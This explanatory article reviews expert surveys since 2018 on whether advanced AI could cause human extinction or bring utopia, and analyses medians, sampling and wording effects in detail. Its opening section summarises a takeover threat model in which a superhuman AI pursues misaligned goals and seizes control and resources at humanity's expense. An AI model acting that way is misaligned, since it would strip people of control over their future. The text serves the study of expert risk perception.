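# What AI experts have said about extinction and utopia in surveys and interviews since 2018

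## The extinction and utopia narratives, and what experts said before 2018

In 1972, the British artificial intelligence (AI) researcher Donald Michie ran an early survey of expert opinion on AI, which included a question about machines taking over human affairs. Such studies have multiplied since 2018, together reaching thousands of researchers, engineers, policy specialists and forecasters. Many include questions about whether advanced AI could destroy humanity and whether it could make human life far better than it has ever been.

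The extinction narrative is the story that advanced AI will or may kill all humans or permanently take away humanity's control of its future. The utopian narrative is the story that advanced AI will bring abundance, health and freedom from drudgery on a scale never seen before. Calling them narratives doesn't imply that they are true or false.

### Strong and weak versions

Both stories appear in their strongest form in manifestos. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto from each of three camps. Its extinction text is *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that works on AI risk. *The Problem* argues that an AI more intelligent than people will pursue goals that do not match human well-being, and will probably try to gain control and resources regardless of the harm to others. In this account, humanity then loses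 its power and dies, either because the AI acts against it or as a side effect of some other project. The utopia text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who expects intelligence, energy and abundance to increase one another until scarcity ends. He claims that more technology can solve every material problem, including those technology causes.

Experts more often hold weaker views than the extinction and utopia narratives. CBS News (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, sees a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans". That estimate is alarming, but someone who holds it may still think humanity is much more likely to survive than not. Experts' optimism falls even further short of the utopian narrative. Tech Brew (2025) described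 a University College London survey in which 54% of 4,260 AI researchers said that AI has more benefits than risks. A respondent could agree with that while expecting only modest benefits, such as better medical scans.

Some scholars reject both the extinction and utopia narratives. The Distributed AI Research Institute, the third case Oldenburg and Papyshev discuss, wants technology to serve marginalised communities and people to be free to refuse harmful systems. Critical scholars of this kind write about present-day surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias. It is hard to see how they should rate the outcomes of a machine on a scale from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" when they do not regard the machine as the right subject.

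### Paired hopes and fears

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, offer a finer sorting. They surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
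| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Control links the two columns, because a capability is roughly a hope while people can direct it and a fear once they can't. The utopian narrative combines immortality, ease and gratification, and the extinction narrative is a version of uprising. The other three fears belong to neither narrative, which matters when reading surveys. An expert who dreads mass unemployment fears obsolescence, but will appear unworried in a questionnaire about extinction.

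For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 members of the British public about all eight ideas. Only ease and immortality drew more excitement than concern. Gratification and dominance worried more people than they excited, although the scheme classes them as hopes. The survey's wording for uprising was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which describes a loss of power but leaves open whether anybody dies.

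### Extinction, disempowerment, catastrophe and bad outcomes

This distinction between losing power and dying recurs throughout the literature. Extinction means no humans remain. Disempowerment means humans survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, so it includes the worst kinds of disempowerment. A "bad" outcome can be any of these, or something people recover from, such as a war or decades of unemployment.

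Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 2% chance that AI causes extinction, a 6% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity instead, and a 22% chance that it causes lesser harms that outweigh its benefits. Without changing her mind, she would answer 2% in a survey about extinction, 8% in one about existential catastrophe, and 30% in one about bad outcomes. Each answer only limits what the others can be, because extinction cannot be more likely than existential catastrophe, which cannot be more likely than a bad outcome.

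Public statements often blur these categories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites two well-known estimates in its case about extinction, though neither is an estimate of extinction. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 10–25% to something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Similarly, Chivers (2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but the article is headlined *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

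The informal term p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, has the same problem. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines it as the probability of human extinction alone, which is narrower than many people's usage. Shendruk objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. The estimates also change easily when repeated. The article quotes Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade", made in September 2026, and a few lines later gives it as the chance of destruction by 2030.

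An estimate's time limit and conditions matter as much as the outcome it describes. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists Hubinger's figure beside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. One cannot rank the three by pessimism, since Williams may think regulation likely and so have a far lower overall figure. For example, someone who gives a 40% chance that a certain kind of AI arrives this century, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, puts the chance of catastrophe from that AI this century at about 4%.

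According to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This opinion about policy doesn't necessarily mean they think extinction is likely, since a person could hold it while putting the risk at 1%, or because they are worried about jobs.

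### Who counts as an expert

Studies of what "experts" think have asked very different groups of people. The research group AI Impacts invites researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. Its survey has run four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the survey leader's *FAQ* on its methods. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the University College London team of O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed a broader group of practitioners in industry, academia and government in more than 90 countries. Other studies survey AI safety specialists, who work to prevent AI from causing harm and mostly chose that job because they thought the danger serious. Written canvasses of "technology experts" include executives, writers and other commentators. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future* focuses on policy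 questions, such as how many states and companies will be able to build leading AI systems in 2035.

Superforecasters are experts in a different sense, because they have a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, usually about geopolitics, and are usually not AI specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the report of a standing panel that includes superforecasters, cites evidence that their accuracy persists over several years. It is unclear whether skill at predicting elections and wars carries over to a technology without precedent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that AI researchers know the systems but necessarily lack a track record in predicting artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work). It adds that surveys may include too many researchers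 who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Given this difficulty, the London team wrote in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answers were valuable for showing how people close to the technology see its risks, not for their predictive power.

### Median and mean

Suppose nine researchers give these probabilities that AI will cause human extinction: 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 40 and 80%. The median is the middle answer in the ordered list, 5%. The mean is the total divided by the number of people, 144 ÷ 9, or 16%. Two respondents account for 120 of those 144 points. If the person who said 80% had said 20% instead, the mean would drop to about 9% and the median would still be 5%.

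In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 1,321 researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Half the respondents gave 5% or less, but a smaller number gave answers high enough to raise the mean to about three times the median. A journalist could accurately report either figure, and readers would get quite different impressions depending on which one was used.

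Who is surveyed can affect the result more than which average is reported. The organisers of that public event, held at Harvard University, asked their audience an adapted version of the question before the event began, and the mean answer was 50.5%. The obvious explanation for the difference is self-selection, since the audience had chosen to come to a talk on existential risk. It may not account for all of the difference, because the organisers had also changed the wording a little and offered ranges instead of a blank.

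### What experts said before 2018

In 1972, Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of those who answered the question on an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. So the field was already split more than fifty years ago, at least about disempowerment. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years.

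*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports these older results, and its own survey is the usual baseline for later work. Müller and Bostrom, both philosophers then at Oxford, sent a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five descriptions of its overall long-run impact on humanity. The figures below are mean percentages.

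| Group | Replies | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI: participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
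| EETN: members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| TOP100: the most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

On average, respondents gave good outcomes a 52% probability and bad ones 31%. The AGI group gave the two extremes, utopia and catastrophe, the highest combined probability, at just over half. The Greek researchers gave utopia the highest probability of any group and catastrophe the lowest.

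Müller and Bostrom describe the divide as one between "theoretical" groups (PT-AI and AGI) and "technical" ones (EETN and TOP100). The "theoretical" label fits the AGI group badly, since they also report that the vast majority of its participants do technical work. The two worried groups, PT-AI and AGI, had both attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. They also replied at much higher rates than the other two groups, and so supplied 115 of the 170 responses. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, instead of the number who replied, lowers the overall figure for existential catastrophe from 18% to about 12%.

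The survey may have suffered from non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from people who don't. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then urged 28 non-respondents by email to take part, and three did. They compared these three replies with the earlier answers on when HLMI would arrive and found no sign that sceptics had stayed away. They admit that three replies are too few to settle the matter, and they report no such comparison for the question on impact.

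Their abstract also goes slightly beyond their data. It links the one-in-three chance of a bad or extremely bad result to the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but the survey question was about HLMI. They did warn that they meant to gauge perceptions, not to make well-founded predictions.

In August 2025 a copy of the paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv, and some websites have since presented it as new research. The data are the same 170 responses collected in 2012 and 2013, about a decade before ChatGPT.

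The survey's 18% is a mean and the 5% from 2023 is a median, so the gap between them doesn't show that researchers have become less worried. The 2023 mean, 16.2%, is close to 18%, but that survey asked different people a different question. AI Impacts, which began its own surveys in 2016, kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly, as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

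The table below lists the main later surveys and forecasting studies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters tried for four months to change each other's minds. Its participant count comes from *Expert Opinion*, an online reference page. The years are when the fieldwork was done, except for the two 2026 entries, which show the year of publication.

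| Year | Who was asked | How many | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Published AI researchers, by AI Impacts | 738 | Dates and probabilities |
| 2022 | Specialists and superforecasters, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 169 | Probabilities of catastrophe and extinction by 2100 |
| 2023 | Published AI researchers, by AI Impacts | 2,778 | Dates and probabilities |
| 2024 | AI researchers in over 90 countries, by O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | Attitudes, and an open question on worries |
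| 2025 onwards | AI experts and superforecasters, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* | Standing panel | Repeated forecasts of AI progress and its effects |
| 2026 | International experts, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 | Ratings of 24 risks over five years |
| 2026 | Experts chosen by the Council on Foreign Relations | 350 | Expectations for AI in 2035 |

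## Repeated surveys asking published AI researchers for probabilities

AI Impacts calls its four surveys of published AI researchers the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In October 2025 it still listed the newest results, from 2024, as "coming soon", but it has since published them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The paper's subtitle summarizes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts lists no later survey, so the most recent answers in the series are about two years old.

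AI Impacts calls the 2024 wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. That looks like a mistake, since its 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents. The 2024 response rate was probably lower too. AI Impacts says the 2024 wave included a link for people to explain why they declined, and that only a handful "out of tens of thousands" used it. If tens of thousands were invited, fewer than one in ten took the survey.

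AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that nearly all the questions stayed the same from 2016 to 2023, which allows a detailed comparison between waves. Researchers' forecasts of when AI will outperform people moved more than a decade earlier in a single year, yet their typical estimate of the chance of catastrophe stayed at 5%.

### Who gets the survey, and which questions

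The series is a repeated cross-section. AI Impacts puts the same questions to a new sample of published AI researchers each time and doesn't follow individuals. A difference between two waves can therefore mean that researchers changed their minds or that different researchers answered.

The surveys invite researchers who recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022, these venues were two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022, AI Impacts invited a random half of the previous year's authors because it had split the email addresses with another survey. In 2023, it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and invited every author it could reach.

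The 2023 survey is the best documented. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Emails to 1,607 of those addresses bounced or failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15%) responded. The 2022 survey, sent to far fewer people, had a 17% response rate.

Before the main mailing in 2023, the survey team tested whether payment would raise the response rate. They offered 5% of the addresses $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and another 5% nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, because the team hoped to attract people regardless of their views on risk.

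Nobody answers the whole questionnaire. Most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which keeps the survey to about 15 minutes and lets AI Impacts test different wordings. The number of answers therefore varies widely between results. Because the groups are random, each should resemble the full set of respondents, although smaller groups give noisier results.

### From "extremely good" to "extremely bad"

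AI Impacts asks every respondent the question that comes closest to comparing the utopian and extinction narratives. As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents assume that HLMI will exist, then divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". AI Impacts gives "rapid growth in human flourishing" as its example of the best outcome and human extinction as its example of the worst.

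*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers in 2016 were 20% for extremely good, 25% for on balance good, 20% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 5% for extremely bad. Each person's answers add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 80% because the median for each outcome may come from a different person. For example, if three people each put all their probability on a different outcome, the median for every outcome is zero.

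Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in 2019, between the first two waves. They contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS the year before, and 524 took part, about 20%. They published the forecasts in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. The median probabilities, as Grace and colleagues report them, were 20% for extremely good, 27% for on balance good, 16% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 2% for extremely bad. Zhang's team had reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so the drop in the "extremely bad" median from 5% to 2%, and its later return to 5%, may not reflect changes in researchers' opinions.

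The table shows the medians at the two ends of the scale.

| Fieldwork | Survey | Respondents | Extremely good | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 352 | 20% | 5% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 524 | 20% | 2% |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 | 10% | 5% |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 | 10% | 5% |

Press coverage has mostly been about the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, which barely changed between surveys. The median for an extremely good outcome halved between 2016 and 2022 and stayed at that level in 2023, though it was still twice the median for an extremely bad outcome.

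The release of ChatGPT cannot explain the loss of optimism, because AI Impacts ran the 2022 survey between 12 June and 3 August, several months before the release and the year before the widely publicised open letters on AI risk. If the 2019 figure is comparable, most of the fall came between 2019 and the summer of 2022, when few people outside the field were discussing extinction by AI.

Grace and colleagues report that the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome also fell, from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and that the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The combined mean for extremely good and extremely bad outcomes fell slightly, so published researchers' answers shifted a little towards the middle of the scale in the year when warnings about extinction became front-page news.

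These means are also the right ones to compare with Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013. Its group of most-cited AI authors, the closest match to the people AI Impacts surveys, had a mean of 8% for existential catastrophe. The 9% in 2023 therefore suggests little change, though the earlier group had only 29 people and the two surveys defined HLMI differently. Müller and Bostrom's overall mean was 18%, but about two thirds of their respondents came from conferences on the theory of AI or on artificial general intelligence, so the fall from 18% to 14% and then 9% may reflect who was asked rather than experts becoming less worried.

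### Hope and fear in the same people

In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, so these averages don't come from one camp expecting utopia and another expecting extinction.

Grace and colleagues call respondents net optimists if they thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and net pessimists if they thought bad outcomes more likely. Net optimists made up 68% of respondents, and 48% of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

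A researcher might assign HLMI a 25% chance of being extremely good, 40% on balance good, 15% neutral, 12% on balance bad and 8% extremely bad. She would then put the chance of a good outcome at 65% and a bad one at 20%, with an 8% chance of something like human extinction. A newspaper could truthfully count her among the majority of AI researchers who expect AI to be good for humanity, or among the majority who see at least a 5% risk of catastrophe.

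If 48% of the 68% of respondents who were optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, they make up about 33% of all respondents. In total, 58% of respondents gave it at least 5%, so more than half of that group were optimists. The other 25 percentage points come from the 32% of respondents who were pessimists or evenly balanced, about four in five of whom gave it at least 5%.

So the survey doesn't support assuming that researchers who accept the extinction narrative reject the utopian one. Many seem to hold weak versions of both, which is coherent if they expect HLMI to be very powerful and are unsure how people will use or control it. However, 5% is a low threshold, and someone who gives either outcome a 5% chance doesn't expect it to happen.

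A minority of respondents put nearly all their probability on good outcomes, and a smaller minority put nearly all of it on bad ones. Seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was.

### Three questions about extinction

"Extremely bad" is vague, so near the end of the survey AI Impacts asks about extinction more directly. Each respondent gets one of three versions at random. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differ in the cause and the time limit. AI Impacts gives the wording and the medians, and Grace and colleagues give the number of answers to each version.

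| Cause and time limit | Answers in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 149 | 1,321 | 5% in both years | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 162 | 661 | 10% in both years | 51% |
| "future AI advances", but "within the next 100 years" | New in 2023 | 655 | 5% | 41% |

In 2023 the mean for the first version was 16.2%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI risks, gives a mean of 14.4% for the version with the 100-year limit. It calls that figure "extinction risk", but the question also covers disempowerment, and the answers don't show how respondents divided their probability between the two. Some respondents mentioned dangers other than extinction in write-in comments.

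The second row looks illogical. Extinction from losing control of AI systems is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Part of the reason may be that the question describes a specific scenario, which can seem more plausible than a vague one.

But the last column shows that the two groups gave rather similar answers. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers like 1%, 5% and 10%. In one group, 51% answered 10% or above, so the median was 10%. In the other, 47% did, so the median fell to the next popular answer, 5%. This difference of four percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size, was enough to double the median.

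The direct questions also produced higher means than the five-outcome question. The mean was 16.2% for the first direct version and 9% for "extremely bad", from largely the same people. If anything, the five-outcome question would be expected to produce the higher mean, because only there were respondents told to assume that HLMI will exist. The format may explain the difference, since respondents to the five-outcome question had to take every point they gave to catastrophe from the other four outcomes, and so had to think about the alternatives, while those answering the direct question only had to fill in a blank.

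Grace and colleagues report no matching set of direct questions about utopia, such as how likely AI is to end poverty or disease within 100 years. If a direct question raises the estimate for extinction, it might raise the estimate for abundance too. The series therefore has much richer data on extinction than on utopia, which is covered only by a single answer option with a one-phrase example.

### Earlier dates, same median

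To estimate when HLMI will arrive, AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities. Someone might give a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 years and 90% within 60 years. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three points, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. If one person's curve gives an 80% chance of HLMI by 2047 and another's gives 20%, the average for 2047 is 50%, though neither of them thinks the chance is 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the resulting dates depend partly on the analyst's choices about how to fit and average the curves.

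AI Impacts also asks about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents have always put this decades later than HLMI, a similar milestone that concerns every task rather than every occupation.

| Wave | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | Median for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
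| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2023 results, changed that to 2060 after small corrections to the code and data.

The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is too large for question wording to explain. AI Impacts asks half the respondents for the year by which HLMI has a given chance of being feasible, and the other half for the chance that it will be feasible by a given year. The second method reliably produces later dates. In 2023 the two groups put the 50% point for HLMI 17 and 34 years away. Even the later estimate was sooner than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. Respondents in 2023 also gave HLMI a 10% chance of being feasible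 by 2027.

The estimate for catastrophe may not have moved because it doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives. In the five-outcome question, respondents assume that HLMI arrives at some point and judge its long-run effects, so someone who now expects it in 2047 instead of 2060 has no reason to change their answer. The same is largely true of the direct question without a time limit. If so, only answers to the 100-year version should rise when HLMI seems closer, and only slightly, because both dates fall well within 100 years. Suppose a researcher raises the chance of HLMI within the century from 75% to 80%, and gives catastrophe a 6% chance if it arrives. The answer rises from 4.5% to 4.8%, and the researcher would probably write 5% both times. AI Impacts first used the 100-year version in 2023, so the first three waves can't be used to test this explanation.

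A second possibility is that having less time before advanced AI arrives is more dangerous, because it leaves fewer years to learn how to control it. People who work on AI safety often argue this. If most researchers believed it, their estimates of catastrophe should have risen between 2022 and 2023, but the median did not rise and the mean for "extremely bad" fell.

Comparing groups of people instead of years gives the argument some support. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others, and AI Impacts reports that their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also higher. But people who studied in different places differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that one belief causes the other.

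Two changes may also have cancelled out. Researchers in 2023 may have thought that AI was coming sooner but also that governments and companies had started to take the danger seriously, with new regulation under discussion in several countries. If so, the people whose predicted dates moved up the most should also have become more confident about safety efforts. Testing this would require surveying the same people again, which AI Impacts does not do. Respondents in 2023 were no more satisfied with the priority given to safety research than those in 2022, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

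The most important explanation is probably a duller one: the median is a poor instrument for detecting change.

In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. About 20% therefore answered from 5% to just under 10%, and most of these presumably wrote 5%. The median falls in that range, and many people could revise their answers without moving it out.

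The constant median of 5% can hide a real shift in opinion, which in this case was towards less worry. In the 2022 survey, 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. If about a dozen of the 559 people who answered had written 10% instead of 5%, the median would have been 10%, and it would have appeared to halve the next year.

That shift may be partly due to who answered. In 2022 only 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023, and about a quarter of the 2022 respondents gave no usable answer to the five-outcome question. If people who thought the extreme scenarios silly were more likely to give up, the 2022 mean of 14% was too high and the fall to 9% is exaggerated. The four venues added in 2023 don't explain the shift, since respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had very similar opinions to the full sample.

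### Attitudes that did change

Researchers' views about safety work changed more clearly than the probabilities they gave. In 2016, 49% of respondents said society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did at the time. The figure was 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

Zhang's team found the same level of support three years before the second wave. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), their other paper from the 2019 survey, reports that 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have more priority. The team described safety broadly, as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following the operator's intentions, so respondents could easily support it without thinking about extinction. Support for safety research seems to have risen between 2016 and 2019, while the median probability of an extremely good outcome was still 20%, so researchers did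 not need to become less optimistic before more of them supported it.

Both teams asked how much priority safety research should have relative to what it had at the time. As safety research grew, researchers who wanted a fixed amount of it should have stopped asking for more. The share who wanted more held steady at 68% to 70%, which suggests that the amount researchers wanted also grew.

AI Impacts also shows some respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with a highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated it more important and more difficult than respondents in 2016 did. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems,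 so many seem to accept the argument but see the problem as one to work on later.

Other answers from 2023 suggest that misinformation worries researchers more than extinction does. AI Impacts gave 1,345 of them eleven scenarios for the next thirty years and asked how much concern each deserved. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe ranked seventh by the share expressing extreme concern. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and that the answers do not distinguish between these reasons. For example, a researcher could rank deepfakes above a rogue AI because deepfakes already exist.

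In 2023, 55% of respondents (down slightly from 59% in 2022) said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. These results are compatible if researchers think the public worries about the wrong things, such as a chatbot that secretly hates people, but have other worries themselves.

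Researchers agreed even less about the best pace of AI progress. Asked in 2023 which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. Only 5% chose "much slower", compared with 16% for "much faster".

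## How far the survey probabilities can be trusted

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys say that small changes in wording alter the answers, that worried researchers are more likely to respond, that the questions steer respondents towards predicting catastrophe, and that AI researchers are poor forecasters. AI Impacts addressed most of these objections on a methodology page in October 2025. Some of its replies are good, but a few of the problems are more serious than it acknowledges.

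### Small changes of wording

The means for the direct extinction questions are in the same illogical order as the medians. AI Impacts reports a mean of 19.4% for loss of control, 16.2% for AI advances in general, and 14.4% for AI advances with the 100-year limit. The time limit lowered the answers, as it should, but naming a specific cause raised them when it should not have.

This mistake is modest, since 19.4% is only 1.2 times 16.2%. AI Impacts replies that every version had a median of 5% or 10%, and this evidence supports that reply. But the three versions use almost the same words, so they are an easy test of consistency. The 100-year limit also had an oddly small effect. Taken literally, the answers imply that respondents expect nearly nine tenths of the danger to fall within a century, but they may have paid little attention to the limit.

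The forecasts of human-level AI were inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task (HLMI) should be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023, respondents' combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Respondents were randomly assigned one question or the other, so the gap must come mainly from the wording or the surrounding questions.

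Adamczewski checked the raw answers and found an equally clear gap between tasks and occupations. Respondents asked for the number of years until an even chance gave a median of 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two questions produced different dates, but they mention two differences between the questions that may matter. Only the people asked when HLMI would arrive were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked when all occupations would be automated first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. They most often named computer and mathematical work. Having just thought about the hardest job to automate,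 people will probably give a later date for all jobs.

Some of the gap may also reflect real disagreement about occupations. Adamczewski found that the probabilities respondents gave for 2080 and 2100 clustered near zero and near certainty, so 2116 is partly an average of two opposing views. A third method used by Grace and colleagues supports the earlier date. They asked respondents how far their own area had progressed towards human ability while they had worked in it, and projected that rate forward unchanged. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for all occupations. However, one area reaching human level is a much smaller achievement than HLMI.

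Adamczewski recommends treating the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation as versions of one question, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Readers rarely see a forecast this cautious. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for human-level AI, and six of those gave only the HLMI date.

The two groups were asked about nearly the same event under different labels, and one put it 24 years away while the other put it 93 years away, almost four times as far. Researchers with a firm date in mind would have given it under either label, so many of them probably worked out an answer on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. They were also answering about AI progress, which is much closer to their daily work than extinction is. A 5% answer about extinction is therefore not accurate to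 within a point or two. If extinction answers are equally sensitive to wording, someone who wrote 5% might have written anything from about 1% to 20% if the question had been worded differently.

### Percentages and odds

A survey of the public suggests that the error could be far larger. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about extinction risk from AI in two ways. Grace and colleagues report that the answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, which is roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

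The researchers changed two things at once, though people often describe the result as the effect of answering in odds instead of percentages. According to AI Impacts, the group with the tiny estimates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Readers disagreed about which change mattered in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One blamed the format, saying that people usually associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections. Another suspected the examples and proposed a test using more common events, such as rolling a five on a die.

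AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant a tiny chance. A person who believes the chance is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or much more, and those answers probably weren't all confused attempts to express tiny chances. This is a good argument against the idea that people rounded up, but a weaker one against the possibility that they had no number in mind and took one from the scale in front of them.

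A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, expected the framing effect to be smaller among the tournament's experts because most already had considered views. This argument applies less well to the AI Impacts sample, where only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts uses this figure to show that campaigners did not fill the sample, but it also means that few respondents had the long-held opinions that might protect them from the effect.

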